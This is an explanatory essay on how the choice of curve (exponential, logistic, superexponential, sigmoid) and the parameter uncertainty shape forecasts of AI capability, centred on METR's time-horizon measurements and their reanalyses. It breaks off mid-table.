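# How the choice of functional form shapes AI forecasts

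## Functional forms, parameters and two kinds of uncertainty

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence systems will reach a given level of ability, how fast they will improve on the way, and what effects they will have. Some ask experts for a date. Others build a quantitative model by choosing equations and putting numbers into them, then compute an answer.

A model's *functional form* is the type of equation it uses to link its quantities, before anyone puts numbers in. A *parameter* is a number inside the equation, which the forecaster estimates from data, assumes, or draws from a probability distribution. For example, if a forecaster assumes that some measure of AI ability doubles every seven months, the functional form is exponential growth and the parameter is the seven-month doubling time. A forecaster who asks how fast a capability is growing has already assumed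 a functional form, because "fast" means different things for a quantity that doubles every year and one that is levelling off.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in one trend line

A measure called the time horizon has both. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, then ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% *time horizon* is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, from 2025.

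Two functional forms stand between the raw record of passes and failures and a trend. One is the success curve, which links the length of a task to a model's chance of completing it. Kwa and colleagues used a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled human, σ is the logistic function, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success drops off. The researchers fit h and β separately for each model. The other form is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates. This line represents exponential growth, and its slope gives a doubling time of 207 days.

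*Parameter uncertainty* means not knowing the right numbers to put in the equations, assuming the equations are right. Kwa and colleagues measured it by resampling their tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitting the line each time, which gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. *Structural uncertainty* means not knowing which equations are right, for instance whether horizons grow exponentially at all. Resampling doesn't measure this, because all 10,000 refits assume exponential growth. A later reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that four different curve shapes fit the measurements about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Its exponential fit, which used more recent models and a revised set of tasks, gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. The earlier interval is about 5.5 to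 7.9 months, so the two do not overlap. The change of tasks may explain part of the gap, but both intervals also depend on the assumption that the doubling time is constant.

When a model has several uncertain parameters, forecasters often use *Monte Carlo simulation*. They give each parameter a probability distribution, draw one value from each at random, run the model, and repeat thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much uncertainty about the parameters affects the forecast. It does not include uncertainty about the equations unless the forecaster draws those at random as well.

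### A toy example

Suppose a quantity stands at 1 today and doubles in the first year. Here are three ways to continue it.

- **Exponential.** Every doubling takes one year, so X = 2^t, with t in years.
- **Logistic, with a ceiling of 1,000.** Growth slows as the quantity nears the ceiling: X = 1,000 / (1 + 999 · e^(−0.694t)).
- **Superexponential.** Each doubling takes 5% less time than the last. The first n doublings take 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 · (1 − 0.95^n) years, which works out as X = (1 − t/20)^(−13.5).

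| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Superexponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 509 | about 11,700 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 971 | about 137 million |
| 20 | about 1.05 million | 999 | infinite |

At year 4 the highest value is only about 30% above the lowest, so measurements that can be off by a factor of two can't distinguish the curves. The superexponential curve reaches twice the exponential shortly after year 6, but the logistic doesn't fall to half the exponential until year 10, when the highest and lowest values differ 23-fold. The infinity at year 20 is a *finite-time singularity*. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the superexponential equation must stop being true at some point before then, but we can't work out when from the equation itself.

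Parameters matter as well as functional form. Suppose a forecaster is sure that growth is exponential but thinks the doubling time could be anything from 0.8 to 1.2 years. At year 10 her range runs from about 320 to 5,800. The logistic value of 509 falls inside that range and the superexponential value is about twice its upper end, so over ten years a wrong parameter can cause an error of roughly the same order as a wrong form. At year 15 her range is 5,800 to 441,000, and the logistic value is far below it and the superexponential value far above. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that when growth is exponential or hyperbolic (the kind that ends in a singularity), margins of uncertainty widen so quickly that a mean or median forecast may be of little use to someone making a decision.

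How much the curves disagree depends as much on the question as on the horizon. The quantity passes 100 after 5.8, 6.6 and 6.8 years on the three curves. It passes 10,000 after 9.9 years on the first and 13.3 years on the second, but never on the third.

### Where the distinction comes from

Statisticians worked this out long before anyone applied it to AI. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1987), in *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, proposed a programme for measuring the uncertainty that enters at the modelling step and carrying it through to the final decision. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, split a model into a set of structural assumptions S and a set of parameters θ whose meaning is specific to S. He objected that analysts search the data for the single best structure and then calculate as if they had known it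 all along, which makes their intervals too narrow. Chatfield (1995), in *Model Uncertainty, Data Mining and Statistical Inference*, judged that uncertainty about the model is likely to be more serious than the other sources of uncertainty, to which statisticians had given far more attention.

At the meeting where Draper presented his paper, David Spiegelhalter described a health authority's projection of the local gonorrhoea rate. A linear regression had projected a 1995 rate of about −12 per 100,000 people, with a range from −28 to 3. Even if the arithmetic was correct, a straight line is the wrong form for a quantity that cannot fall below zero. The interval was calculated from the same straight line, so it did not account for the possibility that the form was wrong.

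Draper's first example is the price of oil. In 1980 a working group at Stanford ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios and focused its report on one "reference" scenario. Averaging the ten models under that scenario gives about $39 a barrel for 1986, with an implied 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. This is weaker evidence about functional form than it seems, because the range already covers ten different model structures. It leaves out the other eleven scenarios, which are assumptions about the models' inputs, and one of those resembled what happened.

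The Challenger space shuttle is a cleaner example. On the night before the 1986 launch, engineers had data from 23 flights, none colder than 53°F, and needed to know how likely damage to the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would be at 31°F. Draper fitted six model structures to the data. Five gave practically the same curve across the recorded temperatures but different estimates at 31°F. Three standard S-shaped curves put the chance of erosion at a given joint at 0.97, 0.90 and 0.85, and a version with an extra term for test pressure put it at 0.88. Adding a squared temperature term to the 0.90 curve lowered its estimate to 0.54. The sixth structure, in which temperature has no effect, gave 0.05, but it fitted the data so badly that Draper calculated only a 0.5% probability that it was correct.

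The choice of S-shaped curve made little difference here, but it mattered a lot whether temperature entered as a straight line or with a bend.

Andrew Ehrenberg, commenting on the paper, asked why Draper had looked only at catastrophes and ignored the thousands of cases in which model choice had gone well. The objection is fair, because two well-chosen failures prove that structural error can be large but provide very little evidence of how often it is.

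### Nesting, or turning a form into a number

The line between structure and parameter is less firm than Draper's notation suggests. Take the toy example again, and write growth as

dX/dt = r · X^φ

so that the speed of growth at any moment is r times the current quantity raised to the power φ. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Above 1, each doubling takes less time and the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. The superexponential curve in the table has φ = 1.074. What looked like a choice between two equations, one with a singularity at year 20 and one without, has become the difference between 1 and 1.074 in a single number.

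This is *nesting*, which means writing a general equation that produces rival forms at different values of one parameter. Draper calls the technique continuous model expansion. His early example is a 1962 analysis in which George Box and George Tiao put an adjustable exponent into the formula for random errors, so that the normal, double exponential and uniform distributions became three settings of one parameter. A forecaster can give φ a distribution, and her Monte Carlo runs will then include slowing, steady and accelerating growth without changing the equation.

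When a model nests several functional forms, uncertainty about a parameter can include uncertainty about which form applies. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) studies a model in which AI progress feeds back into AI research. It takes from earlier work a 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094 for r, a parameter for how strongly research pays off in further progress (a different r from the one in the equation above). The interval includes values on both sides of 1, the critical value above which the model is certain to explode, meaning that it reaches infinity in finite time. The expected wait is inversely proportional to how far the growth exponent lies above its own critical value, so draws barely above that value take very long to explode. With an illustrative distribution that matches the interval, half of the explosive cases arrive within 17.3 months, 7.4% take more than ten years, and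 the average wait is infinite. The paper does not offer these results as a prediction about actual AI development.

In the discussion printed with Draper's paper, John Pratt wrote that structural uncertainty in the shuttle example differed from parametric uncertainty "only in analytical form, not in kind or principle". Alan Gelfand and Bani Mallick disagreed, arguing that a parameter has no meaning until someone has fixed the structure around it. Draper accepted their point: two different S-shaped curves may each have a slope coefficient, but the two coefficients mean different things. The same applies to AI trends. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* notes that "the doubling time" makes sense only if growth is exponential, since under every other curve it changes from year to year. A forecaster who asks experts for the doubling time has therefore already assumed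 exponential growth.

Both sides have something right. A general equation really does convert a doubt about structure into a doubt about a number, but only for the forms it contains. The equation above has no room for the logistic curve. Adding a ceiling K fixes that:

dX/dt = r · X^φ · (1 − X/K)

The general equation is exponential when K is infinite and φ = 1, logistic when K = 1,000 and φ = 1, and superexponential when K is infinite and φ = 1.074. It cannot represent growth that stalls for five years and then resumes, or that switches once from a slow rate to a fast one. Choosing this equation gives those paths, and all others outside it, a probability of zero. Draper recalls Dennis Lindley's rule that a possibility assigned zero probability at the start stays at zero, whatever the data turn out to be.

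Michael Lavine raised a further problem with the shuttle analysis. If engineers had kept collecting data from flights above 53°F indefinitely, the calculation would have settled on the one curve that best fitted those flights and given a prediction with almost no uncertainty for 31°F, where no shuttle had flown. An estimate of φ from the first four years of a trend has the same weakness when a forecaster uses it to forecast year 15.

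### The argument that form is a hidden subjective input

A *hidden subjective input* is a modelling choice that meets three conditions: (1) replacing it with another defensible option would change the forecast's conclusion; (2) the modeller settled it by judgement, because the evidence left more than one option open; and (3) the modeller does not tell the reader that it was a judgement. The term does not imply that the choice was careless or that anyone concealed it. An equation printed in full is still hidden in this sense if the modeller does not say nearby that another equation would have fitted as well.

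The claim that functional forms in AI forecasts are inputs of this kind has four premises:

1. The evidence does not select one functional form.
2. The plausible forms give different conclusions.
3. The choice among them therefore rests on the forecaster's judgement.
4. The forecaster does not show it to readers as a judgement.

Any one of them can fail while the rest hold, and they fail for different reasons.

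Sometimes evidence is enough to choose between functional forms. In the toy example, a single measurement at year 10, even if wrong by a factor of two, would distinguish the superexponential curve from the other two. More often evidence only narrows the choice, as the shuttle data did when they nearly eliminated one structure and left five.

Different curves can also support the same decision. All five model structures remaining in Draper's shuttle analysis put the chance of erosion above one half, and Draper found that accounting for the extra uncertainty strengthened the case against launching. The parameters may also be so uncertain that the choice of form makes little difference to the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that some inputs to forecasts based on computing power span orders of magnitude, and that one of them, the share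 of the brain's computation that matters for general intelligence, may dominate the discussion of timelines.

When the evidence does not determine the functional form, something other than judgement may do so. Theory may determine it, as when a known mechanism implies a particular equation. A forecaster may also average over several forms instead of choosing one, although she then needs judgement to set their weights. In practice, much of the choice comes down to convenience. The US National Academies' *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) lists mathematical and computational considerations and budget constraints beside expert judgement among the things that shape a model. For the premise that judgement decides to cover such cases, "judgement" has to include the decision to let convenience count.

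Forecasters can tell readers which functional forms they considered and why they chose one. David Cox described a 1988 report on the future incidence of AIDS in England and Wales that showed a fairly non-technical audience the results of eleven models, said that errors arising from the choice of model were the most important kind, and devoted two pages to the merits and limits of each. He doubted that probabilities for the eleven models would have added anything except "bogus quantification". *Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for AI models that answer without writing out their reasoning, and its appendix compares an exponential trend with a linear and a hyperbolic one. It prefers the exponential because it fits slightly better than the hyperbolic curve and far better than the straight line, stays stable when the data are resampled, and yields a doubling time, which is convenient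 to report. Readers of the appendix can see that only the fit is evidence about how horizons grow and that the other two reasons are matters of convenience.

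## Fitting different curves to the same measurements of AI progress

METR publishes the data behind its time horizons, so other researchers can check whether the data support one functional form over others. METR's method assumes a form at each of its two stages. It estimates each AI model's horizon from a logistic success curve, then estimates the doubling time from an exponential trend through the horizons. Replacing the logistic curve usually changes a forecast by months, but replacing the exponential trend can change it by years.

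### The success curve

METR's task suite for 2026, called Time Horizon 1.1, has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and an AI model typically attempts each task eight times. For each model, METR finds the 50% horizon h and the steepness β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Tasks from large families count for less, so twenty similar tasks can't dominate the result. The same two numbers also give the horizon at 80% success:

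80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

In METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with the organization, examined how much these figures depend on the shape of the curve. He focused on Opus 4.6 because it had the longest time horizon at the time. Few tasks were long enough to show where its success rate drops, so the assumed curve affected its result more than any other model's.

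The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short, easy tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. If a model passes only 90% of tasks on which the curve gave it a 99.9% chance, the fit incurs a heavy penalty, which a shallower curve reduces. The shallower curve also lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. Barry demonstrated this by editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edited results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

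He then tried eleven alternatives. Some kept the logistic shape but capped the chance of success at 99.5%, or gave every AI model the same slope. One used a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly, and another used a Weibull curve, which statisticians use for survival times. Splines and rolling averages assumed very little about the shape. The highest estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest estimate of its 80% horizon was about twice the lowest. Estimates for other AI models generally varied less. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, but the estimates generally stayed inside METR's published confidence interval.

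Barry also checked which curve predicts best. He left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and scored its predictions for the missing family. The logistic curve with one shared slope did best on both of his scores, but the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions were close behind. His figures imply that the shared-slope curve puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours, about 30% below METR's estimate.

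### Reasons for expecting a particular curve

Theory might choose a curve where the fit can't. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant-hazard model, in which an AI agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of success then halves with every additional h:

p(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

The constant-hazard model has only one parameter, so it fixes the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about three times shorter. METR's curve has two parameters, which let the ratio vary. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and for Opus 4.6 the ratio is about ten. Errors in the recorded task lengths flatten the fitted curve and exaggerate the ratio, but it is still about six after Barry's rough correction. The constant-hazard model therefore seems too steep, at least for recent AI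 models.

The Weibull curve nests it. Raising t/h to a power k gives

p(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

which is Ord's model when k = 1. Barry's Weibull estimates for Opus 4.6 imply a k of about 0.5. If k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute is lower in long tasks than in short ones.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a justification for the logistic curve instead. The Bradley–Terry model uses players' strengths to predict who wins a game, and here the players are the AI agent and the task. If the agent's strength is h and the task's is t, the agent wins with probability h/(h + t), which is METR's logistic curve with β = 1. The post argues that noisy measurements of task length are a reason to let β vary.

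All three curves imply that Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time on tasks of 11 or 12 hours, but their predictions for longer tasks differ widely. On a 120-hour task, the logistic curve with METR's parameters gives a 20% chance of success, the Weibull curve about 11%, and the constant-hazard model 0.1%. The longest task in the suite takes about 30 hours, so the data can't show which prediction is right. The choice of curve could matter much more for estimating how often an AI model completes a three-week project than for estimating its 50% horizon.

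### Other sources of error in a horizon

The choice of tasks affects a horizon more than the choice of curve does. Barry considers it the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. When he removed METR's public tasks, roughly 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from five machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes the older suite for having only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the best models of 2025, so that passing one or two more could raise a model's horizon noticeably.

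The task lengths are uncertain too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses, which METR uses when it has no successful human attempt, fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are probably exaggerated, because the most extreme values in noisy data usually are. To correct for this, Barry added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The standard logistic estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 38 minutes, compared with 7 hours 51 minutes for the shared-slope version and 6 hours 49 minutes for the Weibull curve. Much of the disagreement between the curves disappeared, so it may have come from how each one handles noise. Barry warns against relying on the exact numbers, since adding a comparable amount of noise sometimes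 had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

METR's equation also assumes that difficulty for an AI model is a linear function of the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve was close to straight in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of 30 minutes are apparently not much harder for AI models than tasks of 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds much less difficulty than the next tenfold increase. These estimates also predicted held-out results better.

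Other analyses had accepted the straight line. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks from AI models' results on several benchmarks. It found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, and that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* plotted the same relationship, found little curvature, and concluded that the linear form was decent. It raised more concern about the scatter around the line. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI models as a typical task 4.7 times longer.

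If Fithian is right, some of the apparent progress up to late 2024 came from the flat stretch, because the best models' horizons were passing through it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 29 minutes in October 2024. The flat stretch doesn't explain the later rise in the longest horizon, to about 12 hours by February 2026, because all of that rise was where Fithian's curve is close to a straight line.

At 80% success, the estimated horizon depends on how it is defined. The reanalysis distinguishes a *typical* horizon, the length at which an AI model passes 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty, from a *marginal* horizon, the length at which it passes 80% of the time on tasks drawn at random. Very hard tasks pull the marginal figure down. For one of the latest models in the data, the typical horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal one about 5 minutes, while METR's own figure was 42.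 The reanalysis originally described METR's method as computing the typical horizon. METR staff replied that it was closer to the marginal one, because they fit the curve to every task of a given length, and the reanalysis's author agreed that the description was wrong. Barry's own Bayesian model also used the marginal definition, but its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. He suggested that the reanalysis got such low figures because it included tasks whose lengths METR had only guessed.

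### What an error in the horizon does to a forecast

These disagreements matter much less for forecasting when AI models will reach a distant horizon than for judging what a particular model can do. Kwa and colleagues gave an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and assumes a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is then eight doublings away, which would take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

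The same arithmetic applies to the choice of success curve. If horizons double every 4.3 months, as the Bayesian reanalysis estimated, overestimating every horizon by a factor of 1.5, or 0.58 of a doubling, makes a forecast wrong by two and a half months. METR (2026), in a January note on the measure's limitations, reported that horizons for computer tasks that require looking at a screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Even a gap that large is a delay of only about two years if both kinds of horizon grow at the same rate.

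An error that affects only the newest models is worse because it changes the slope of the trend. If Opus 4.6's horizon is overstated by a factor of 1.5 while horizons from two years earlier are correct, the horizon actually doubled 5.0 times over those two years, not 5.6, and the doubling time is 4.8 months instead of 4.3. Barry found several problems of this kind. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made every success curve too shallow. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

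*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the doubling time more directly by carrying the uncertainty about human completion times through both stages. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved them up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis couldn't test for the bias that would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. METR would then have underestimated the length of those tasks compared with the easier ones, which could change the doubling time.

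### The shape of the trend

All of those checks use an exponential trend. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues compared it with a straight line and a hyperbola, and both fitted poorly. The exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in log horizons with only two parameters.

The researchers considered more flexible curves but decided against them because, with 12 frontier models, they thought extra parameters would be more likely to overfit than to improve the forecast. A double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows, is almost identical to an ordinary exponential when the extra growth is slow. The early part of a logistic curve also looks like an exponential, and without any sign of levelling off, they considered it essentially impossible to predict whether or when horizons would plateau. Random-growth models that can grow to infinity have very wide uncertainties. The researchers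 thought these might be appropriate in a long-range forecast, but modelling them was outside the scope of the paper.

This is a reasonable way to choose a curve for summarising the past. It gives weaker support for extending that curve for several years, because a curve the researchers never fitted might also have explained 96% of the variation. Most of their reasons concern simplicity and the number of data points, and would have applied whatever the true shape was. The paper reports all these reasons, so readers can see that the exponential was a choice.

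*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted some of the missing curves. It used results from the newer suite for models up to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and estimated task difficulty, AI models' abilities and the trend in ability together. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a linear trend in ability means exponential growth in horizons. Besides the linear trend, it fitted a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. The author described using the quadratic as "somewhat arbitrary" and included the S-curve for no particular reason.

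All four fitted about equally well. The reanalysis scored them by how much probability each assigned to observations left out of the fit, added up on a log scale, and the best and worst totals were about 6 points apart. These are the dates at which three of the trends reach two distant horizons at 50% success, with 95% intervals:

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
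| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

The S-curve almost never reaches either threshold. The 125-year threshold comes from another group's forecasts, where it marks the point at which AI could take over coding.

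For the one-month horizon, the choice between a linear and a quadratic trend moves the average date by ten months, which is less than the 14-month width of the linear trend's interval. A forecaster who reported the linear trend with that interval would not be badly misled about the date if the quadratic were correct. For the 125-year horizon, the same choice moves the average date by 31 months, which is more than the interval's 28-month width. The S-curve is a much bigger problem for both forecasts, because it implies that AI may never reach either horizon, and no interval around a linear trend includes that possibility.

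The intervals are also too narrow, as the post points out, because the analysis treats human completion times as exactly known.

The data exclude growth slower than exponential. The power law could have represented such growth, but the fit put the exponent firmly on the faster side. When the author tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, the estimated date of the singularity stayed where the prior had put it, because the data did not constrain it.

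### Does a longer record help?

METR staff replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that most of the curves probably wouldn't fit the earlier models. One staff member guessed that a linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The guess was plausible, since a curve that bends sharply upward after 2023 has to be nearly flat before then, which doesn't match the measured horizons.

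Refitting the curves to all the data, including the older suite, brought their scores closer together, to within about 3 points, so the longer record didn't distinguish between the four shapes. None of them fit quite right, because growth visibly speeds up around 2024 and a single smooth curve is hard to fit to the data both before and after that change.

In a comment on the post, Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, described fitting a trend with one sharp bend. The bend fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times the slope before. A procedure for combining models gave the bent line 64% of the weight and the straight line the rest. He still thought the two fitted almost equally well and called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

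*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used a test closer to what a forecaster has to do. For the logarithm of METR's horizons and three other measures of capability, it fitted eight curves to data up to some date, measured how well they predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. On METR's horizons and two of the other measures, a single straight line fitted to data from 2023 onward did worse than curves that allowed for a speed-up. The best of the eight across those three measures was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in writing before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was roughly two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems,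 one straight line did best.

A past speed-up is compatible with quite different futures. Epoch AI's pair of lines implies that growth changed once, when reasoning models arrived, and has been exponential at the new rate since, whereas a quadratic or hyperbolic curve implies that growth is still accelerating. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves also predicted well, and said that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Choosing the pair of lines therefore depends partly on believing that reasoning models caused the speed-up. That explanation is a good one, since they arrived at about the right time, but it also implies that the next new training method could change the growth rate again.

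None of the eight curves has a ceiling. The quadratic, for example, could bend upward but not downward, because Epoch AI ruled out negative values for its squared term. The test is good evidence that progress sped up after 2023, but it could not have shown that progress was about to level off.

### A sigmoid that bends in 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a curve that levels off fits the record just as well as an exponential. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the last from November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, fell on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

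Which curve fits better depends on how one measures error. Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid that minimised squared errors in raw minutes. METR chose the exponential that minimised squared errors in logarithms, which treat each error as a ratio. Suppose a curve predicts 4 minutes for an early model whose real horizon is 2 seconds, and 120 minutes for a recent model whose real horizon is 160 minutes. The squared error for the recent model is about 100 times larger in raw minutes, but the squared error for the early model is about 275 times larger in logarithms, because 4 minutes is 120 times the real horizon.

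A curve fitted in raw minutes therefore has to match the last few models but can be wrong by almost any ratio on the earlier ones. From late 2024 to late 2025, horizons in raw minutes rose in nearly a straight line, much like the middle of a sigmoid. An exponential fitted in logarithms has to match GPT-2 as closely as GPT-5, so it loses some accuracy on recent models, where a small percentage error amounts to many minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two scores isn't fair. They also note that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their main model has more parameters than METR's.

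Fitting the logarithms of the time horizons seems better than fitting the raw minutes. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so a horizon of two hours can easily be off by an hour, while a horizon of two seconds can't. Squared errors in raw minutes treat those two measurements as equally precise. There is some reason to give recent models extra weight, since they are more relevant to a forecast, but a forecaster can do that with logarithms too.

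Later models provide a better test than either score. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so it can at most double from there. The leading models closest to the June 2025 inflection point were o3, released in April with a horizon of about 110 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August with about 137. A sigmoid that passes between them in June has a ceiling of roughly four hours. Only weeks after the paper appeared, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more.

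Those last two figures come from the newer suite, which also changed the estimates for older models. METR's announcement of Time Horizon 1.1 (2026) put GPT-5 at about 3.6 hours. On the same suite, the longest horizon more than tripled in the six months after GPT-5 and had more than quadrupled by the time of Mythos Preview. The sigmoid allowed less than a doubling, so it was wrong within a year.

The exponential with its original doubling time of seven months was also too low. Extended from GPT-5, it gives a horizon of about 6.5 hours for the best model of February 2026. A doubling time of 4.3 months gives 9.4 hours, which is closer to 12 and well within METR's usual error. The exponential form still fit because forecasters had already shortened the doubling time.

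Forecasters can likewise keep a sigmoid matching the record by refitting it with a higher ceiling each time a stronger model comes out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* objects that when a sigmoid is fitted only to its early, exponential-looking part, tiny changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. This is a good reason to ignore any particular ceiling estimated this way, including the four-hour one, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

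Ge and colleagues also made an argument that doesn't depend on the single sigmoid. They suggested that a model's horizon is the product of two technologies, the base model and its training in reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. They proved that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids looks roughly exponential until the last one bends, after which the product flattens. In this account, exponential progress lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. Their fit put the bend for base models in November 2024 and the bend for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecasts stay close to METR's until about July 2026 and then plateau.

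This version is harder to dismiss, because it explains the past without assuming that one technology improves exponentially forever. Its weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the data can't be used to predict when the next breakthrough will come. If we assume one every couple of years, the same equations give a forecast close to METR's. The evidence since July 2026 also goes against the plateau. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. The exception was work that requires judgement. For example, when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

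### Running out of long tasks

METR's tasks became too easy for the best models just as the remaining curves began to diverge, so new data helps less to separate them than it normally would. In January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the larger suite as "nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

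An AI model's horizon is easiest to estimate when the suite has many shorter and longer tasks. As the horizon approaches the length of the longest task, there are fewer failures to show where the success curve falls, so the estimate depends more on the curve's assumed shape and on a handful of tasks. For example, a METR researcher wrote in METR's January note that Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. The longest tasks also have the least reliable lengths. Barry reported that people had successfully completed only about 5 of the 30 longest, so METR staff estimated the lengths of the rest.

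The upper limit on what METR can measure makes it harder to tell whether growth is speeding up or levelling off. If METR can only say that a model's horizon is at least 16 hours, we can rule out ceilings below 16 hours, but we can't tell whether growth since the previous model was exponential or faster. A real plateau at 20 hours would also be hard to distinguish from an apparent one caused by a lack of harder tasks in the test suite.

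The November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The Bayesian reanalysis gives an idea of how long tasks must be to distinguish the two trends. On average, its quadratic trend reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027, ten months before its linear trend does. At 4.3 months per doubling, the two horizons would differ fivefold in November 2027, which measurements with an error of a factor of two could detect. Both horizons would be longer than any task in Time Horizon 1.1, so METR would need reliable human times for tasks that take people from about a week to several months.

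## Doublings that get easier or harder

A forecaster who doubts that time horizons will keep growing exponentially can express that doubt with one parameter. The *doubling factor*, d, is the time or effort needed for one doubling divided by that needed for the previous doubling. Growth is exponential if d is 1, superexponential if d is below 1, and slower than exponential if d is above 1.

The superexponential curve in the toy example had a d of 0.95. If the first doubling takes time T, the same sum as in that example shows that N doublings take

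T · (1 − d^N) / (1 − d)

or simply NT when d is 1. When d is below 1, d^N shrinks towards zero as N grows, so even infinitely many doublings finish by T/(1 − d).

Suppose the longest horizon today is 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months. Fourteen doublings bring the horizon to roughly 125 working years of 2,000 hours each. These are the waiting times in months:

| Horizon | Doublings | d = 0.9 | d = 1 | d = 1.1 |
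| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
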